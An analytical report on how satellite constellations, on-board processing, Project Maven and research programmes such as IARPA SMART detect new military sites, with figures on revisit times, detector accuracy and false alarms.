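Going from one satellite to seven cut the median time to detection from 3 hours 46 minutes to 48 minutes, but most of the gain in early detection came with the first three. For the slowest tenth of sources, detection took about 10 hours 15 minutes with three, five or seven satellites. The satellites all travel in a single orbital plane, so they can't observe a place outside their path until Earth's rotation carries it underneath. A constellation spread over several planes, such as ICEYE's, should reach diminishing returns later.

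A median revisit time can also hide long gaps. For the full set of satellites, the median was under two hours, but one gap in ten lasted more than 14 hours. Brief events remained hard to catch. In simulations, seven satellites intercepted 11.5% of five-minute transmissions, compared with 2% for one satellite. They intercepted 37% of hour-long transmissions. Satellites can photograph a foundation trench on a later pass because it stays visible for weeks, but they may never capture missiles that move from one shelter to another in twenty minutes.

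### Processing on board

A satellite has to wait for contact with a ground station before it can deliver an image. Erol and colleagues describe contacts of 10 to 15 minutes, during which a satellite has tens of gigabytes to send. If it sends images in the order it took them, an important one may wait hours to days behind hundreds of pictures of cloud or empty sea.

A computer on the satellite can analyze the images and send the important ones down first. Earlier missions showed that this works in orbit for simple tasks. Phi-Sat-1, for example, used a neural network to identify cloudy images before transmitting any data. Power is the main constraint, because a small satellite has only a few watts to spare for computing.

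*EarthSight*, which Erol and colleagues presented in 2025, divides the work between ground and orbit. Users write their requests as logical conditions, such as "cloud-free AND ship present AND ship is military". A computer on the ground predicts how much each satellite will be able to transmit at its next contact, and sends up a plan of which checks to run on which images. The satellite does not run every check. It starts with those most likely to rule an image out quickly, scoring each one as

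(chance the check fails × accuracy × number of conditions it affects) / running time

An image that fails moves down the queue, but the satellite never deletes it. The researchers timed the software on two small commercial processors and fed the results into a simulation of a whole constellation. In a scenario based on intelligence monitoring, they measured the time from a satellite's first contact with the ground to the delivery of an important image. The slowest tenth of important images took at least 47 minutes with an earlier on-board system and at least 21 minutes with *EarthSight*. On the more powerful processor, the earlier system would need 172% of the electricity the satellite generates, compared with 61% for *EarthSight*.

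The 26 minutes saved do not include the wait for that first contact, and that wait can last hours. The system also searches only for what someone has requested. An unfamiliar kind of factory would not match any condition, so the satellite would probably send its image down late, with the low-priority material.

In *SAT-Edge-Agent*, He and Xu (2026) added a language model that takes an instruction in ordinary words, calls a program that finds objects in the image, and writes a short report. They ran the system on a low-power board on the ground, 20 times with one image and 20 times with two, and all 40 runs finished. With one image, the process took 29.4 seconds on average, including 0.9 seconds to find the objects. The system passes on the list of objects before it writes the report, so a program that cues another satellite need not wait for the text. Even the full half minute is short compared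 with the wait for a ground station. He and Xu did not test how accurate the detections were, and the system has not flown in space.

A faster link to the ground would shorten the larger delay. Capella Space has put a laser communications terminal on its Acadia-10 satellite for this purpose.

### Why nobody can watch everywhere in detail

Vantor collects more than 3.5 million square kilometres of 30-centimetre imagery a day, which it describes as the most of any commercial provider. At that rate, covering Earth's land once would take about 43 days, even with no overlapping images and no cloud. Coverage takes this long mainly because the satellites have a narrow view. Each of Vantor's newest satellites photographs a strip 10 kilometres wide and circles Earth about 15 times a day. Even if one of them photographed continuously on the daylight side of every orbit, it would need about 270 days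 to cover the whole equator once.

Radar satellites also capture only a small fraction of the world's land in close-up each day. ICEYE's newest satellites can each take up to 500 images a day. If all 82 satellites the company has launched were still working and could match that rate, they could together cover about 1 million square kilometres a day, or 0.7% of the world's land, in close-up images measuring 5 by 5 kilometres.

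Photographing all land hourly in daylight at 30 centimetres would take roughly 500 times Vantor's present capacity. The images would have about a hundred times as many pixels per square kilometre as Planet's, and the satellites would have to send them down during the same short contacts with the ground. Companies are working to close part of this gap. Vantor plans a fleet of 40-centimetre satellites for frequent monitoring from 2027. Spatial Source's *Vantor plans new 20cm, 40cm satellite fleets* describes this as an attempt to end the trade-off between resolution and how often satellites revisit a site. Planet wants to bring forward its Owl satellites for monitoring broad areas, according to Aviation Week's *Planet Eyes Faster Owl Constellation Fielding*.

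For now, satellites can image a known site several times a day in fine detail, but a new site in an unwatched region first appears as a few changed pixels in a daily image. A sharp image follows only if a person or program notices the change and requests one. A builder who knows the satellites' orbits can reduce the chance of being noticed by working between passes, as India did before its 1998 nuclear tests. The volume of images also reduces that chance. In August, NRO (2026) quoted Adkins on the data its satellites now send down: "we don't have enough humans to go through all this".

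## Project Maven and the shortage of analysts

Project Maven is the US Defense Department's main programme for using software to examine images that analysts have no time to view. It began in 2017 with drone video, and by 2026 US forces were using a system developed under the programme to choose targets in a war with Iran. Officials credit Maven with very large gains in speed. Most of these gains are in finding and striking familiar kinds of object, which is a different task from recognising a previously unknown factory.

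### Too many images

In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company since renamed Vantor, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports the estimate in its explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* At that rate, reviewing Maxar's images as they arrive would take about 20,000 analysts if the 85 years count only working days, or about 31,000 if they count every calendar day. Markham told Congress that NGA has over 15,000 people for all its work.

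Drone video created the same problem on a smaller scale. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. Even the video that people did watch used up a great deal of labour. In one case that Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, discuss, five people stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. (Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, has written a history of Maven.)

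Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until late 2021, has said that before systems like Maven existed, analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data from separate sources and 3% analysing it. These figures are rough, but they help to explain why Maven grew beyond image recognition. If they are right, doubling the speed of analysis would have saved 1.5% of an analyst's time, while halving the time spent gathering data would have saved nearly half.

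### From drone video to targeting

Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, writes in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that the US military tried automatic target recognition in the 1980s and 1990s, but changes in weather, lighting or terrain easily disrupted the software. By 2016 neural networks trained on large numbers of examples were doing better. According to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, one of Cukor's colleagues paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. In a demonstration, the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. This persuaded Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, who approved Project Maven in April 2017 and wanted it in use by the end of the year.

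Maven met that deadline, but special forces in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles. During one raid it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives a much better figure for an early deployment in the Middle East, about 80% accuracy after a week of combat trials. The two figures may measure different things. For example, a program that finds 80 of 100 real vehicles but also marks 100 other objects as vehicles has 80% recall but only 44% precision.

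Google supplied some of the early algorithms. After its employees protested in 2018, the company decided not to renew its contract, which ended in 2019. Another firm maintained the algorithms until Apple bought that firm in early 2020 and stopped the work. Cukor had wanted Google to build a digital map where users could click a detection to get its coordinates. He took the idea to Palantir, a data-integration company whose software he had helped introduce in Afghanistan in 2011. Palantir's version became Maven Smart System.

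Publicly, Maven was a project to sort drone footage, but *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026) reports that Cukor and his backers had wanted to use AI for targeting from the outset. The Army first assigned an intelligence brigade to the project. Cukor found a keener partner in the 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice and wanted better targeting for its artillery. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that this shift took attention and money away from intelligence analysis, which set back the intelligence community's own plans for the funding.

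The corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the first exercise, in late 2020, algorithms helped identify an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images. Passing the target to a Marine missile unit took more than 12 hours, and the same step now takes less than a minute, according to Republic World's *US Army’s Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System*. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used Maven to find Russian forces and sent their positions to the Ukrainians. It shared 70 positions on some days and 267 on its busiest.

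### Two Mavens

In 2022 the Pentagon split the programme. NGA was to produce the computer-vision models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office would pay for Maven Smart System and manage its text-based functions. That October, Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* that Congress was holding up the transition. NGA took over its part in January 2023. According to Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023), NGA's part became a program of record, an established programme with its own place in the budget, on 7 November 2023.

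Maven Smart System took longer to become a program of record. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, ordered the department to give it that status by the end of the fiscal year in September and placed its oversight wholly under the Chief Digital and AI Office. The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

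That autumn the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office, after President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that by late November Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was directing Maven Smart System. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell who is responsible for the system's errors.

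### How the system works

Maven's image recognition starts with labelled training data. People draw a box around each object in a large set of images and name it. They include images without targets, and difficult cases such as partly hidden vehicles, so that the network learns what to ignore. Training adjusts the network until its boxes and names closely match the human labels.

The trained network, called an object detector, takes a new image and produces a list of boxes, each with a name and a confidence score. Operators set a threshold, the lowest score they want to see. A lower threshold catches more real targets but raises more false alarms. A conventional detector can name only the kinds of object in its training data. It either ignores an unfamiliar object or labels it as something similar.

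Maven Smart System marks each detection with a yellow box on the user's screen, and a person then reviews the label. Reviewing labels is much faster than searching the whole image, but it still requires people. Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said in 2025 that the agency received millions of detections a day (MeriTalk, 2025). Reviewing one million detections at five seconds each would occupy about 174 people for an eight-hour shift. At a minute each, it would take more than 2,000 people.

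Reviewers under pressure may stop looking closely. One officer described the work to Manson as rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's warning that the pace is eroding people's ability to cross-check the system's output.

Confirmed detections go onto a shared map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data, including images and intercepted signals. A user can select a target on the map, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order an attack and watch the result. Large language models, added more recently, help users look for patterns across thousands of detections. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes an official as saying that the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems.

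The detectors need frequent retraining because conditions change. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that one algorithm was getting worse as the weather shifted, and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators sometimes switched off algorithms that were losing accuracy. Pierson writes that secrecy rules routinely deny developers the data they need for retraining.

Computing power has been another constraint. Whitworth said in 2024 that Maven had begun to slow because it still had the same computing capacity as in 2017, though a year later he said NGA had bought enough to meet demand. In September 2026 James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, still called computing one of the department's biggest challenges, because the department cannot use commercial data centres to train models on classified data.

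### What the performance figures measure

| Result | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time cut by as much as 80% "in some cases" | Markham, from military commands' reports | Time to find objects that users already wanted to find |
| About 30% of basic analytic work automated | Markham | The share of routine work that NGA's tools do |
| About 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000 | Probasco | Staff needed to find, choose and assign targets in an exercise |
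| Target hand-over cut from over 12 hours to under a minute | Republic World | Time to send a target to a firing unit |
| More than 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours in Iran | CSIS | Strikes carried out with the system's help |

The 80% figure is the most relevant to warning, but nobody can convert it into days of warning without knowing how long detection took before, how many commands reported such a gain and which objects they were looking for.

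NGA's 30% figure describes ordinary analytic work rather than the best cases, but the gain is small compared with the growth in images. If software does 30% of the routine work and people do the rest, the same staff can handle about 1.4 times as many images as before. NGA thinks its data could triple. To keep up without hiring, the agency would have to automate about 77% of the work. This estimate assumes that the work grows only as fast as the data and that checking the software takes no time, so the true requirement could be higher.

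The more striking comparison, between 20 people and 2,000, is about targeting. The 2,000-person cell handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and had a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. The 18th Airborne Corps matched that performance with 20 people in exercises, where participants knew there were targets to find. The system also automates requests, approvals and weapon assignments, which could account for much of the saving in staff.

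Army leaders hoped to go further and choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour. At that rate, a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. That could be enough to confirm a tank in a clear image, but not to work out what an unfamiliar industrial complex produces.

The figures for Iran count strikes, which also depend on aircraft, munitions and plans made before the war. US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or roughly a third of the first day's total. Manson said many of the targets may have been moving or may not have been on existing lists. The published totals do not separate these from targets that planners had chosen beforehand, or show how many Maven found first.

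Manson also reports an NGA official's estimate that computer vision raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models raised it to 5,000. The second increase came without any improvement in the detectors, so faster targeting does not necessarily mean the system detects more.

### Accuracy compared with human analysts

Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's accuracy was about 60% and fell to 30% in snow, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024). In the first weeks of the war in Ukraine, the algorithms were not adapted to snow or tanks. Developers gathered more satellite images and retrained the algorithms overnight, using the long column of Russian vehicles heading for Kyiv.

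Even if the software identifies only 60% of tanks, it can find more than analysts do when there are too few analysts to examine every image. Suppose that 100 tanks are spread evenly across a large set of images, and analysts have time to examine a tenth of them. They would identify about eight tanks, while software that examined every image would identify 60, or 30 in snow. Analysts would do better than the software only if they could examine at least 71% of the images in good conditions, or 36% in snow. Precision also matters because analysts have limited time to check detections, but the Bloomberg figures do not include a false-alarm rate.

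Checking the software's detections does not reveal the tanks it missed. *AegisBench*, a 2026 study of software that looks for missing people in aerial images, explains that recall can fall close to zero in some conditions, and that an operator who sees no detections at night cannot tell whether nobody is there or the system has stopped working. It points out that human oversight works only when people can see the errors. It recommends publishing recall separately for conditions such as night, smoke and rain, and having the system recognise those conditions in flight. The software and its targets differ from Maven's, but any detector that shows people only what it has found has the same weakness.

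The Bloomberg figures date from April 2024 or earlier, and CSIS reports that Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024. A Maven algorithm intended for drones could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in summer 2025, but Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition on such drones had not been successful. One difficulty was fitting the software to many different types of drone. NGA has begun testing models against common standards for accuracy and reliability, and had accredited two by May 2025.

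### Finding something new

Maven's record is a poor guide to how well AI can identify a builder's new factory. Unlike a tank, the factory may have no labelled examples, and its appearance may not reveal its purpose. C4ISRNet's *Differentiating a port from a shipyard is a new kind of problem* describes a contest in which algorithms struggled to distinguish types of site in satellite images. Some competitors suggested that certain sites had no distinguishing features when seen from above. A port and a shipyard both have docks, cranes and large sheds, and an analyst might tell them apart only by watching activity there over several months.

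Because buildings stay in place, a detector has repeated chances to recognise them. If it has a 30% chance of recognising an object in any one image, and the chances are independent between images, it has an 83% chance of recognising the object at least once in five images. But if the object belongs to no category the detector has learned, the chance is negligible in every image. Daily coverage would then produce a long record of the factory's construction without raising an alarm.

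The time savings also matter less for a slow buildup. Handing over a target 12 hours sooner can determine whether a missile launcher is still there when the weapon arrives. For a factory that takes eighteen months to build, 12 hours is about a thousandth of the build time. Noticing the site months earlier could save far more time, but neither the Scarlet Dragon exercises nor the strike totals from Iran show whether AI can do that.

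### The case for Maven as a warning tool

Maven's supporters can fairly answer that targeting is in some respects harder than detecting a buildup. Before a strike, the military may need to know whether a tank is a T-72 or a T-90, while an analyst watching for a buildup may need to know only that many tanks have arrived. Pierson makes this distinction herself. A detector too unreliable for choosing targets could still give useful warning by counting vehicles at a base and reporting a sudden increase.

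Software can also flag something without identifying it; change detection, for example, could pick out an unfamiliar type of building. Pierson considers this technology mature and blames its slow uptake on institutions. Analysts still do most of their scanning by hand, she writes, because agencies hold them personally responsible for their judgements and have few rules on how far to trust a machine's output. She wants software to make the first pass by default and people to concentrate on meaning and intent. Her account runs only to January 2026, and she gives no recall or precision figures for finding new construction.

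China is her main example of wider use. She cites open-source reporting on Chinese systems that continuously compare ships and construction around disputed features in the South China Sea with a normal baseline. This suggests that automated monitoring for new construction is practical, at least in places a government already watches closely.

Supporters also say that automation frees analysts' time for harder problems, as Markham told Congress. If software counts the aircraft at a hundred airfields, the analysts who used to count them could search for new sites, though that would depend on their managers. Maven's funding moved from intelligence analysis to artillery once the Army's targeting needs looked more promising.

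NGA's plans for Maven would bring it closer to providing warning. Whitworth said in 2025 that the next stage would detect potential threats and behaviours as well as objects (Smith, 2025, *NGA Maven Program Exploring Potential Threat Prediction Using AI*). Analysts would help train the models and would need other evidence to corroborate a predicted threat before anyone briefed a commander or the president. Manson sees a possible use around Taiwan, where a Chinese military exercise could conceal preparations for an invasion and AI might recognise that the activity departed from the usual pattern.

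In July 2026 NGA also asked companies for AI that could detect geographic change worldwide (Vance, 2026, *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions*). The agency wants it mainly to keep its basic maps and terrain data up to date. Software that finds new roads and buildings could also detect the first signs of an unlisted factory, but someone would have to pass those changes to analysts looking for one.

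## Two experiments in automatic search

Two American research projects tested how well software can search a whole region for sites that nobody has listed. A group at the University of Missouri searched part of China for surface-to-air missile sites, which have a familiar layout, and published results in 2017 and 2020. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a programme called SMART in 2020 to find large construction projects of any kind. Both used software that is now several years old, but any search for rare sites still has the same problem with false alarms.

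### Missile sites in south-east China

The Missouri group searched about 90,000 square kilometres along China's south-east coast, an area roughly the size of Portugal that contained 16 known missile sites. According to *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020), the group trained a neural network on 101 sites elsewhere in China, so none of the 16 were in its training data. As examples of empty land, they used places 5 kilometres north, south, east and west of each training site.

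The program first cut satellite images with 1-metre pixels into 19.7 million squares called chips, each 299 pixels wide. Neighbouring chips overlapped by 75%, so any point on the ground appeared in about 16 of them. The network scored each chip from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to a missile site, and the program discarded every chip that scored below 0.9.

The next step, clustering, relied on the overlap. A real site should score highly in many neighbouring chips, while a chance resemblance may do so in only one or two. The program therefore strengthened each remaining detection by adding the scores of its neighbours, multiplied by a weight that falls with distance:

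weight = e^(−*d*/*R*) for neighbours closer than *R*, and 0 beyond

Here *d* is the distance to the neighbour and *R* is 300 metres. A neighbour 75 metres away contributed 78% of its score, and one 225 metres away contributed 47%. The program merged each group of nearby detections into one candidate location, added up their strengthened scores, and ranked the candidates so analysts could start with the most promising.

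The 2017 search followed much the same procedure with an older network and smaller chips. It produced about 2,100 candidates covering 135 square kilometres, which cut the area people had to examine by a factor of 660. Reviewing the candidates took 42 minutes on average, 81 times faster than searching the region by eye, which implies about 57 hours for the visual search. The 16 sites include two newer ones that the 2017 study found, so the method had already added sites to an existing list.

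Reviewers spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each candidate, which is plausible because a missile site's launch pads form a recognisable pattern. The images already existed, so these times exclude the wait for a first usable image of a new site.

### Why an accurate detector can still be useless

Even a very accurate detector produces more false alarms as the search area grows. Cannaday and colleagues calculate that a detector that is right 99% of the time would make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres. Their example uses images with half-metre pixels, divided into chips 128 pixels wide that each overlap the next by half.

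The number is so large because each chip covers a square only 64 metres wide, and the detector moves 32 metres between chips. It therefore has to make nine or ten million decisions, and one in a hundred is wrong. If missile sites were as common there as in south-east China, the area would hold about two of them, so almost all of the errors would be false alarms.

Checking 88,000 alarms at 1.2 seconds each would take 29 hours. People could search the same 10,000 square kilometres by eye in a little over six hours at the speed of the visual search in the Missouri experiment. The detector would therefore make the search slower unless software first merged or filtered the alarms. Cannaday and colleagues also warn of "error fatigue", in which analysts who see too many false alarms lose confidence in the software.

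The general relationship is

precision = *rn* / (*rn* + *fA*)

where *n* is the number of real sites in the area, *r* is recall (the share of them that the detector finds), *f* is the number of false alarms per square kilometre and *A* is the area searched. Precision depends on how common the target is, so a figure measured for one kind of target says little about another.

*Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (Chern, Groener and colleagues, 2020) describes a Lockheed Martin detector trained on 12,214 fracking wells in the United States, Canada and Russia. It was tested on images of 120 square kilometres of North Dakota, a region absent from its training data. The images contained 44 wells, and the detector found 90% of them with a precision of 85%, which means about 40 wells found and seven false alarms. If a missile-site detector had the same recall and raised false alarms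 at the same rate per square kilometre, it would find 14 of the 16 sites in the Missouri search area and raise about 5,250 false alarms. Its precision would be only 0.3% because the missile sites are much more thinly spread than the wells.

That comparison is only illustrative, because missile sites and wells look different and the North Dakota images may not be typical of the surrounding land. But it shows why a benchmark in which targets are common can be a misleading guide to how a detector would perform in a search for rare ones.

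Computing speed is a much smaller obstacle. The Lockheed system searched the whole of Pennsylvania, 119,000 square kilometres, in two hours on one graphics processor and reported 3,200 wells. With four processors it ran about four times as fast. People spent 404 hours labelling the training images.

### Looking for launch pads and vehicles

In 2020 the Missouri group tried two ways to reduce the false alarms. A newer network alone cut the number of candidates from about 2,100 to 354 without losing any of the 16 real sites. That still left 338 false alarms, or about 21 for every real site.

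The group then trained separate networks to recognise the parts of a missile site: launch pads, missiles, launcher vehicles and groups of such vehicles. These networks searched a square 640 metres wide around each candidate, using sharper images with half-metre pixels. A small additional network then classified each candidate as a likely site or not, based on the number of each kind of object found within 150 metres of its centre. A quarry or a sports ground might resemble a missile site in outline, but it is unlikely to contain launchers.

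| Stage of the 2020 search | What remained | Real sites among them |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the images into chips | 19.7 million chips | 16 |
| Keep chips scoring at least 0.9 | 2,079 chips | 16 |
| Merge neighbouring chips | 354 candidates | 16 |
| Check for launch pads, missiles and vehicles | 55 candidates | 16 |

The last step removed 88% of the false alarms, leaving 39, and raised precision from 4.5% to 29%. Four other versions of the method also found all 16 sites and cut errors by at least 85%.

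A stricter version left only 11 false alarms but missed one site. It scored better overall because the usual measure weights recall and precision equally. It would be worse for warning, because dismissing the looser version's 28 extra false alarms would take about half a minute at 1.2 seconds each, whereas the missed site might stay unknown for months.

The perfect recall may overstate how well the method works. With only 16 sites, a method that finds 83% of sites in the long run would still find all 16 about one time in twenty. The group also tried more than 200 combinations of networks and settings, and the best of so many results on one small set of sites is probably partly due to luck. Recall also counts only known sites, so any site in the region that both people and software had missed would not affect the score.

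Even so, the result is encouraging for searches of this kind. China has about 107 times the area of the search region. If a search of the whole country produced false alarms at the same rate, there would be about 4,200, and one analyst spending a minute on each could check them all in about 70 hours. However, the approach works because someone already knew that missile sites have launch pads and vehicles, and had thousands of pictures of each.

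### SMART and the four phases of construction

IARPA's SMART (Space-based Machine Automated Recognition Technique) programme avoided the need to know what a site was for. IARPA's *SMART* page describes the programme's aim as alerting analysts to changes of interest worldwide and "erasing strategic surprise". IARPA asked for proposals in February 2020. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and the research organisation MITRE helped test the results. Kitware's *GeoWATCH Overview* mentions five competing teams, while *Tracking Changes on Earth's Surface* names six that advanced to the programme's second stage.

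Heavy construction has no single telltale sign. Dump trucks also drive on motorways and park outside their owners' homes. Ground that turns from green to brown may be a future factory, but it may equally be a ploughed field or a felled forest. The software therefore had to recognise a sequence of events. The test team, Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity*, divided that sequence into four phases:

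- *No activity*: the land as it was before work began.
- *Site preparation*: clearing, levelling and shaping the ground.
- *Active construction*: laying foundations and putting up buildings and supporting infrastructure.
- *Post construction*: all visible work has finished.

The programme had planned a finer division, but people could not reliably tell the extra phases apart in the available images.

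A site had to cover more than 8,000 square metres, slightly more than a football pitch, to count. That area includes all the land the work disturbs, so the building itself can be much smaller. SMART counted factories, power stations, warehouses, shops, offices, schools and blocks of flats. It excluded detached houses, golf courses, solar farms, and roads or car parks that were not part of a building project. These exclusions made sense for a benchmark, but some matter for warning, because the first visible sign of a hidden industrial project might be a new road or a field of solar panels. SMART trained its software to ignore both unless they came with a building.

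The teams could combine images from four sources.

| Source | Pixel width | Typical interval between images |
|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 | 15–30 m | 15 days |
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m in its sharpest colour bands | 5–10 days |
| WorldView | 0.3–0.5 m in its sharpest mode | 1–6 months |
| Planet | 3–5 m | 1 day |

The smallest qualifying site fills about nine of Landsat's 30-metre pixels and 80 of Sentinel-2's 10-metre pixels. WorldView captures it in more detail, but perhaps only a few times a year. Much of the programme's work went into correcting for haze, viewing angle and differences between cameras, so that software could treat pictures from all these satellites as one sequence.

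To score the teams, annotators searched 25 regions for construction between January 2014 and August 2021, marked each site's outline and labelled its phase in every usable image. By 2023 they had found 1,388 qualifying sites in about 4,600 square kilometres and labelled the phases of 1,174. The teams could train their software on 17 of the regions, and the testers kept the other eight secret to check whether it worked on places outside its training data. A second, rougher set of labels added more than 28,500 sites in 84 regions.

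As these counts show, construction is so common that even a perfect detector would swamp an analyst looking for a weapons plant with correct alarms, and people would still have to decide which sites mattered. In SMART's main regions, a new site appeared about every two days, in a combined area that would fit inside a square 68 kilometres wide. Missouri's search had the opposite problem, because missile sites were so rare that false alarms far outnumbered them.

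### How the teams' software scored

For finding sites, the main measure was the F1 score, which combines recall and precision:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 of 43% could mean that the software finds 43% of sites and that 43% of its alarms are real, or that it finds 60% of sites with a precision of 34%. Because F1 counts detections regardless of size, software could score well by drawing enormous outlines, so the testers also measured how much of the construction-free land lay inside false alarms. They measured how often the software named the right phase, and the average number of days between its estimate of when a site entered a phase and the true date. They also measured how far off it was in predicting when construction would end.

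Goldberg and colleagues described these measures but gave no scores for the teams. The most detailed figures come from Kitware, an American software company that led development of the GeoWATCH system. In *WATCH*, Greenwell, Crall and colleagues (2024) tested an early version on the 17 public regions. They used only free Landsat 8 and Sentinel-2 images and features that other programs had extracted from them.

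Their best model had a mean F1 of 43.1%. It scored 71% in one region and 0 in another, so the average is a poor guide to how it would do in a new place. A model trained from scratch on the satellite images alone averaged 30.5%. On average, the best model wrongly flagged 2.5% of the land without construction, which would be about 25,000 square kilometres in a search of a million. The Missouri search narrowed its region to 0.15% of the original area, but it had sharper images and a much more distinctive target.

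Because teams also trained on the public regions, the withheld ones are a better test. *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) charts scores that the programme's external evaluators reported to the team. Over 18 months, GeoWATCH's F1 rose on both the training regions and the withheld ones, which suggests the system was learning something general about construction. The text discusses the trend but does not state the scores. Kitware's *IARPA SMART Project Builds on Construction Detection Mission* (2024) reports that the team exceeded its targets for detecting construction by the end of the second stage, but gives neither the targets nor the results.

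BlackSky, the satellite company whose construction detector also came out of SMART, has disclosed less about its detector's performance. In 2025 McVicar and colleagues published example detections from Florida and New Zealand and said that numerical results might follow. The outlines in these hand-picked examples fit the construction sites well, including some where workers had only begun to clear the land, but the examples cannot show how many sites the software missed.

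### Dating a site and flagging it early

The later version of GeoWATCH that Crall and colleagues describe worked in two steps. It first searched the whole region at a resolution of 10 metres. For each kind of satellite, it combined all the images from a year into one by taking the median value of each pixel, which removes most clouds and passing vehicles. A neural network then marked places where construction seemed likely, and the program drew an outline around each. In the second step, the program examined each outlined area at a resolution of 2 metres and assigned a phase to each image. It dated the start of the work from the first image that showed site preparation.

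Some of its settings suit the benchmark better than a search for secret facilities. The program discarded any outline smaller than 7,200 square metres because SMART did not count sites that small. It also discarded any outline larger than 8 square kilometres, which removes obvious errors but would also remove a very large industrial complex if the program drew it as a single outline.

A more serious limitation for warning is that the system worked retrospectively. A picture that combines a whole year of images is complete only when the year is over. The version that Greenwell and colleagues tested used 11 pictures spanning the three years before and the three years after the date in question. Bare earth is much easier to recognise as site preparation when a picture from two years later shows a finished warehouse on the plot, but someone monitoring the plot at the time would not have that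 later picture. BlackSky's model likewise used images from the beginning, middle and end of each sequence.

Goldberg and colleagues list no measure of how soon after ground-breaking a system would have flagged a site. The error in dating phases is the gap between the estimated and true dates, regardless of when the estimate was made. If software running in 2021 dated the start of work on a site to 10 March 2018, and the true date was 3 March, its dating error would be seven days, even though the warning would have come about three years late.

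One of the test team's goals in 2023 was to process images in small batches as they arrived, which it called closer to how the system would be used in practice. A fair test of warning would give the software the images in the order the satellites took them, withhold later images, and record the date of the first correct alarm. It would also have to count the false alarms up to that date, because software could always give an early alarm by flagging every patch of bare soil.

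That trade-off can be estimated. Suppose a program waits until *k* clear images in a row show a change before it raises an alarm. With *R* as the revisit time and *p* as the chance of a clear pass, the average wait of *R* × (1/*p* − ½) for a single clear image becomes

*R* × (*k*/*p* − ½)

if the weather on each pass is independent and the program recognises the change every time. With a 30% chance of a clear view and three confirming images, the delay is about 10 days for a satellite fleet that passes daily, 48 days for one that passes every five days, and five months for one that passes every 16 days. The benefit is a steep fall in false alarms. If one image misleads the program 1% of the time, three independent images would all do so once in a million.

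In practice, errors are rarely independent. A ploughed field looks like cleared ground in every image until the crop grows, so a third picture a day later adds little. The average project in SMART's data lasted about two years, so a delay of 48 days would use up less than 7% of that time, compared with about half of a three-month project.

### Methods and results since SMART

The first change-detection methods compared two images of the same place. This is still useful, but season, shadow and camera angle can produce differences unrelated to construction. Other methods follow each patch of ground through a long series of images, learn its normal seasonal cycle, and flag lasting departures from it. GeoWATCH used the output of one such method as an extra input. Newer neural networks learn from image sequences directly and can combine evidence across dates and satellites, so a cloudy image from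 one satellite matters less if another had a clear view. In Greenwell and colleagues' tests, withholding either Landsat or Sentinel-2 images from a model trained on both plus the extra features lowered its F1 score by only 1.4 to 2.4 points.

The Onera benchmark contains pairs of Sentinel-2 images from 24 cities, and software must mark every pixel that has changed. Without retraining, GeoWATCH classified about 95% of pixels correctly, but its F1 was 8%. Most pixels had not changed, so a program could score highly on accuracy while missing nearly all the change. After some retraining, GeoWATCH's accuracy stayed at 95% and F1 rose to 43%, still below the 52% of the best competing method that used the same three colour bands. Part of the gap comes from a difference in the task, since Onera also counts roads and demolition.

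SMART later turned to shorter events, such as the festivals Kitware gives as examples, including Burning Man. These gatherings appear and vanish within weeks, so they resemble a military field camp more than a factory. Averaging a year of images helped GeoWATCH find buildings, but it would probably erase events this short. In 2025 Kitware presented the final outcomes of the four-year programme, with improvements meant to help others use the software.

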